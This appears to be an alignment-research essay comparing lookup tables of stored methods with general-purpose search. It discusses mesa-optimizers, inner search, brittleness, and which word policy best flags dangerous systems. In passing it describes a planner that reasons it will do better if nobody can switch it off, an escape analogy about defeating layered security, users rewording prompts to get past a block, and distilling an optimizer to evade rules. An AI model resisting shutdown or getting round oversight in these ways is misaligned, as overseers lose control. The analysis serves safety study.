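A table and a general optimizer that do equally well on the same million objectives may still differ on everything else. The table has no method for an objective that isn't on its list, and it can also fail at a listed objective when conditions change. A stored method can respond to what it observes, but once all its responses have failed, the table has no others. *Searching for Search* describes general-purpose search as a process that must handle such changes, and that finds useful features of each problem while it runs and breaks the problem into smaller ones.

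The difference matters most when people are trying to stop the system. Suppose the inhabitants of a world have twenty defensive measures and can use any combination of them. A drone with a separate reflex for each combination needs 1,048,576 reflexes, but if the measures don't interact, a drone needs only twenty, one for each measure. Either drone could conquer this world as surely as an optimizer could. But if the inhabitants invent a twenty-first measure that works, it will keep working against both drones, while an optimizer may find a way round it. A drone is as dangerous as an optimizer only if its reflexes already cover everything its opponents will do.

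A table with a plain index also never combines its methods in new ways. A million methods give 10^12 ordered pairs and 10^18 sequences of three. Most would be useless, but some might do things that no single method does, as with the methods for fetching keys and opening cupboards. A person or a planning program with access to the table could search for these combinations, and would be much more capable with a broad table than with a narrow one. An inspector who finds each method harmless by itself therefore can't conclude that the table is safe to give to everyone.

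Hubinger expects a fixed switch statement to be easy to interpret, and worries more about systems whose objectives change in a feedback loop with their own optimization. That seems right for the table's selector, but an inspector who read one method a day would need about 2,700 years to read a million of them. Still, an operator who finds a harmful method can delete it and leave the rest working. A search program has no such entry to delete, since it uses the same code for harmful and harmless objectives. Its operator could block harmful requests, but a user might get past the block by rewording one.

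A commenter's comparison of three prisoners, posted below *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow*, suggests another difference. Alice thinks only about escaping. Carol would walk through an open door but never plans to escape. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day and spends the other hour planning his escape. The prison has five layers of security, each 90 per cent reliable. If the layers fail independently, they have a 99.999 per cent chance of holding Carol. But Alice and Bob will look for a situation in which all five layers fail at once. The commenter concludes that Bob is nearly as dangerous as Alice, and that the danger depends on whether any substantial part of a system's behaviour is optimization for a bad goal.

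A table of purely ad hoc methods resembles Carol, unless one of its methods contains an escape plan. A table that runs a small search program for unlisted objectives may be more like Bob if someone gives it a bad objective that isn't in the table. An operator can also test the safeguards against every method in a pure table, and safeguards that pass should keep working against those methods in the same conditions. Tests against a planner offer less assurance, because a planner that fails once may later find a better plan.

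Tables and general-purpose search, as Wentworth defines it, both take their objective as an input, so waiting for someone to supply one doesn't make a table safer than that kind of optimizer. Both differ from a mesa-optimizer with an objective that nobody supplied. Tables and planners differ more in what they do after receiving an objective. A planner with a harmless objective may work out that it will do better if nobody can switch it off. A table will resist being switched off only if the stored method already includes that step, which is quite possible if an optimizer wrote the method.

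### Does search fail more catastrophically?

Vendrov suggests in *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* that search may be the more dangerous mechanism. Any sufficiently capable system could be lethal, but Vendrov's intuition is that, at a given level of capability, search processes are more brittle than control processes, such as a thermostat's, and more likely to fail catastrophically in new conditions.

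A very simple program can behave in complicated ways. Vendrov gives the example of the 3n + 1 rule, which halves even numbers, and triples odd numbers and adds one. Starting from 26, the rule reaches 1 in 10 steps. Starting from 27, it takes 111 steps and climbs as high as 9,232. A search program's output can be just as sensitive to small changes in its input. If a small change in the price of steel makes a factory without safety guards slightly cheaper than one with them, a program that searches for the cheapest factory will switch to the dangerous design. A table will keep returning whichever design is stored in it, even if the price changes.

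Vendrov calls these implications speculative and offers no experiment to support them, and there are several objections. Simple rules can also fail in ways that are hard to foresee. A comment below *Malign generalization without internal search* mentions "death spirals", in which ants that follow one another get stuck walking in a circle. The commenter thinks this could happen without any internal search. *Searching for Search* also predicts that systems that cope with changed objectives will be built from separate modules, which makes an unusual input less likely to break them.

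Part of the disagreement is about what counts as brittle. In new conditions, a search program may stay competent but pursue the wrong goal, like the network that went to red things instead of doors, while a pure table is more likely to stop working. Barnett's lander shows that rules without search can also act competently but produce the wrong result, if they respond to a misleading pattern.

The idea of a table and a search program being equally capable is also unclear. If they are equal only on listed objectives in familiar conditions, the search program is more capable elsewhere, so some of its extra danger comes from its extra ability. If they are equal everywhere, something in the table's selector or methods must generalise, and it is no longer a table of purely ad hoc methods.

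In the comments, Vendrov explained that "search" meant roughly that a system behaves as if it were going through possible solutions, especially in conditions unlike those of its training, so the claim is more about behaviour than mechanism. Vendrov also suspected that AlphaZero's policy network, which learns to imitate the results of a search, might fail in similar ways even if it doesn't search. A table could too. If an optimizer wrote the table's method for making cheap nails, the factory it describes may have no guards because the optimizer left them out.

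### Three policies for the word

People who want to use the word "optimizer" could count every sufficiently broad table, as Chantiel suggests, or exclude tables whose methods are unrelated. They could also use separate words for how broad a system is and for whether it searches. *Searching for Search* makes a similar distinction between optimization as behaviour and optimization as the structure of a computation. The policies give these results for four systems:

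| System | Count broad tables | Exclude tables | Separate words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of a million burglary methods | Detected | Missed | Broad, no search |
| Table of a million crossword solutions | False alarm | No alarm | Broad, no search |
| Reflex drone | Missed | Missed | Narrow, no search |
| Planner for almost any goal | Detected | Detected | Broad, searches |

If people count broad tables as optimizers, they will inspect some harmless ones, such as the crosswords. They may also waste time looking for objectives the tables don't have, or expect the tables to invent new plans. They will still miss dangerous systems that are narrow.

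Excluding tables avoids these false alarms but misses the burglary table. A developer could also run a dangerous optimizer on a million objectives, store the methods it produces and delete the optimizer. The resulting table would be exempt from any rule that applied only to optimizers, but it could do the same harm on those objectives. Missing such a table seems a worse mistake than inspecting some crosswords unnecessarily.

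Separate words take more work, because someone has to assess each system twice, and both assessments will have borderline cases. The two words also describe the burglary table and the crossword table identically, so an inspector still has to read the list of objectives. The inspector also has to check what the drone does, because the words alone give no reason for alarm about it. But the words help an inspector decide what to do next. For a broad table, the inspector should check the list, control who can make requests and consider how users might combine the methods. For a planner, the inspector should ask where its objective comes from and expect plans that nobody has seen before. For a narrow system without search, the most useful test is to change the conditions, such as the colour of the landing pad.

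In the discussion under *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow*, participants disagreed in a similar way about how broad a term should be. One would rather people accidentally worried about a problem that was too general than one that was too specific. A co-author of *Risks from Learned Optimization* accepted that the term "mesa-optimizer" makes extra assumptions, but thought it too limiting to talk only about systems that behave badly in new conditions, and expected solutions to come from specific assumptions about how agents work internally.

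Chantiel's policy is reasonable if people use the word "optimizer" only as a signal to look more closely, since missing a burglary table would probably do more harm than an unnecessary inspection. If they also use the word to predict how a system will fail or to choose a remedy, separate words are worth the extra work.
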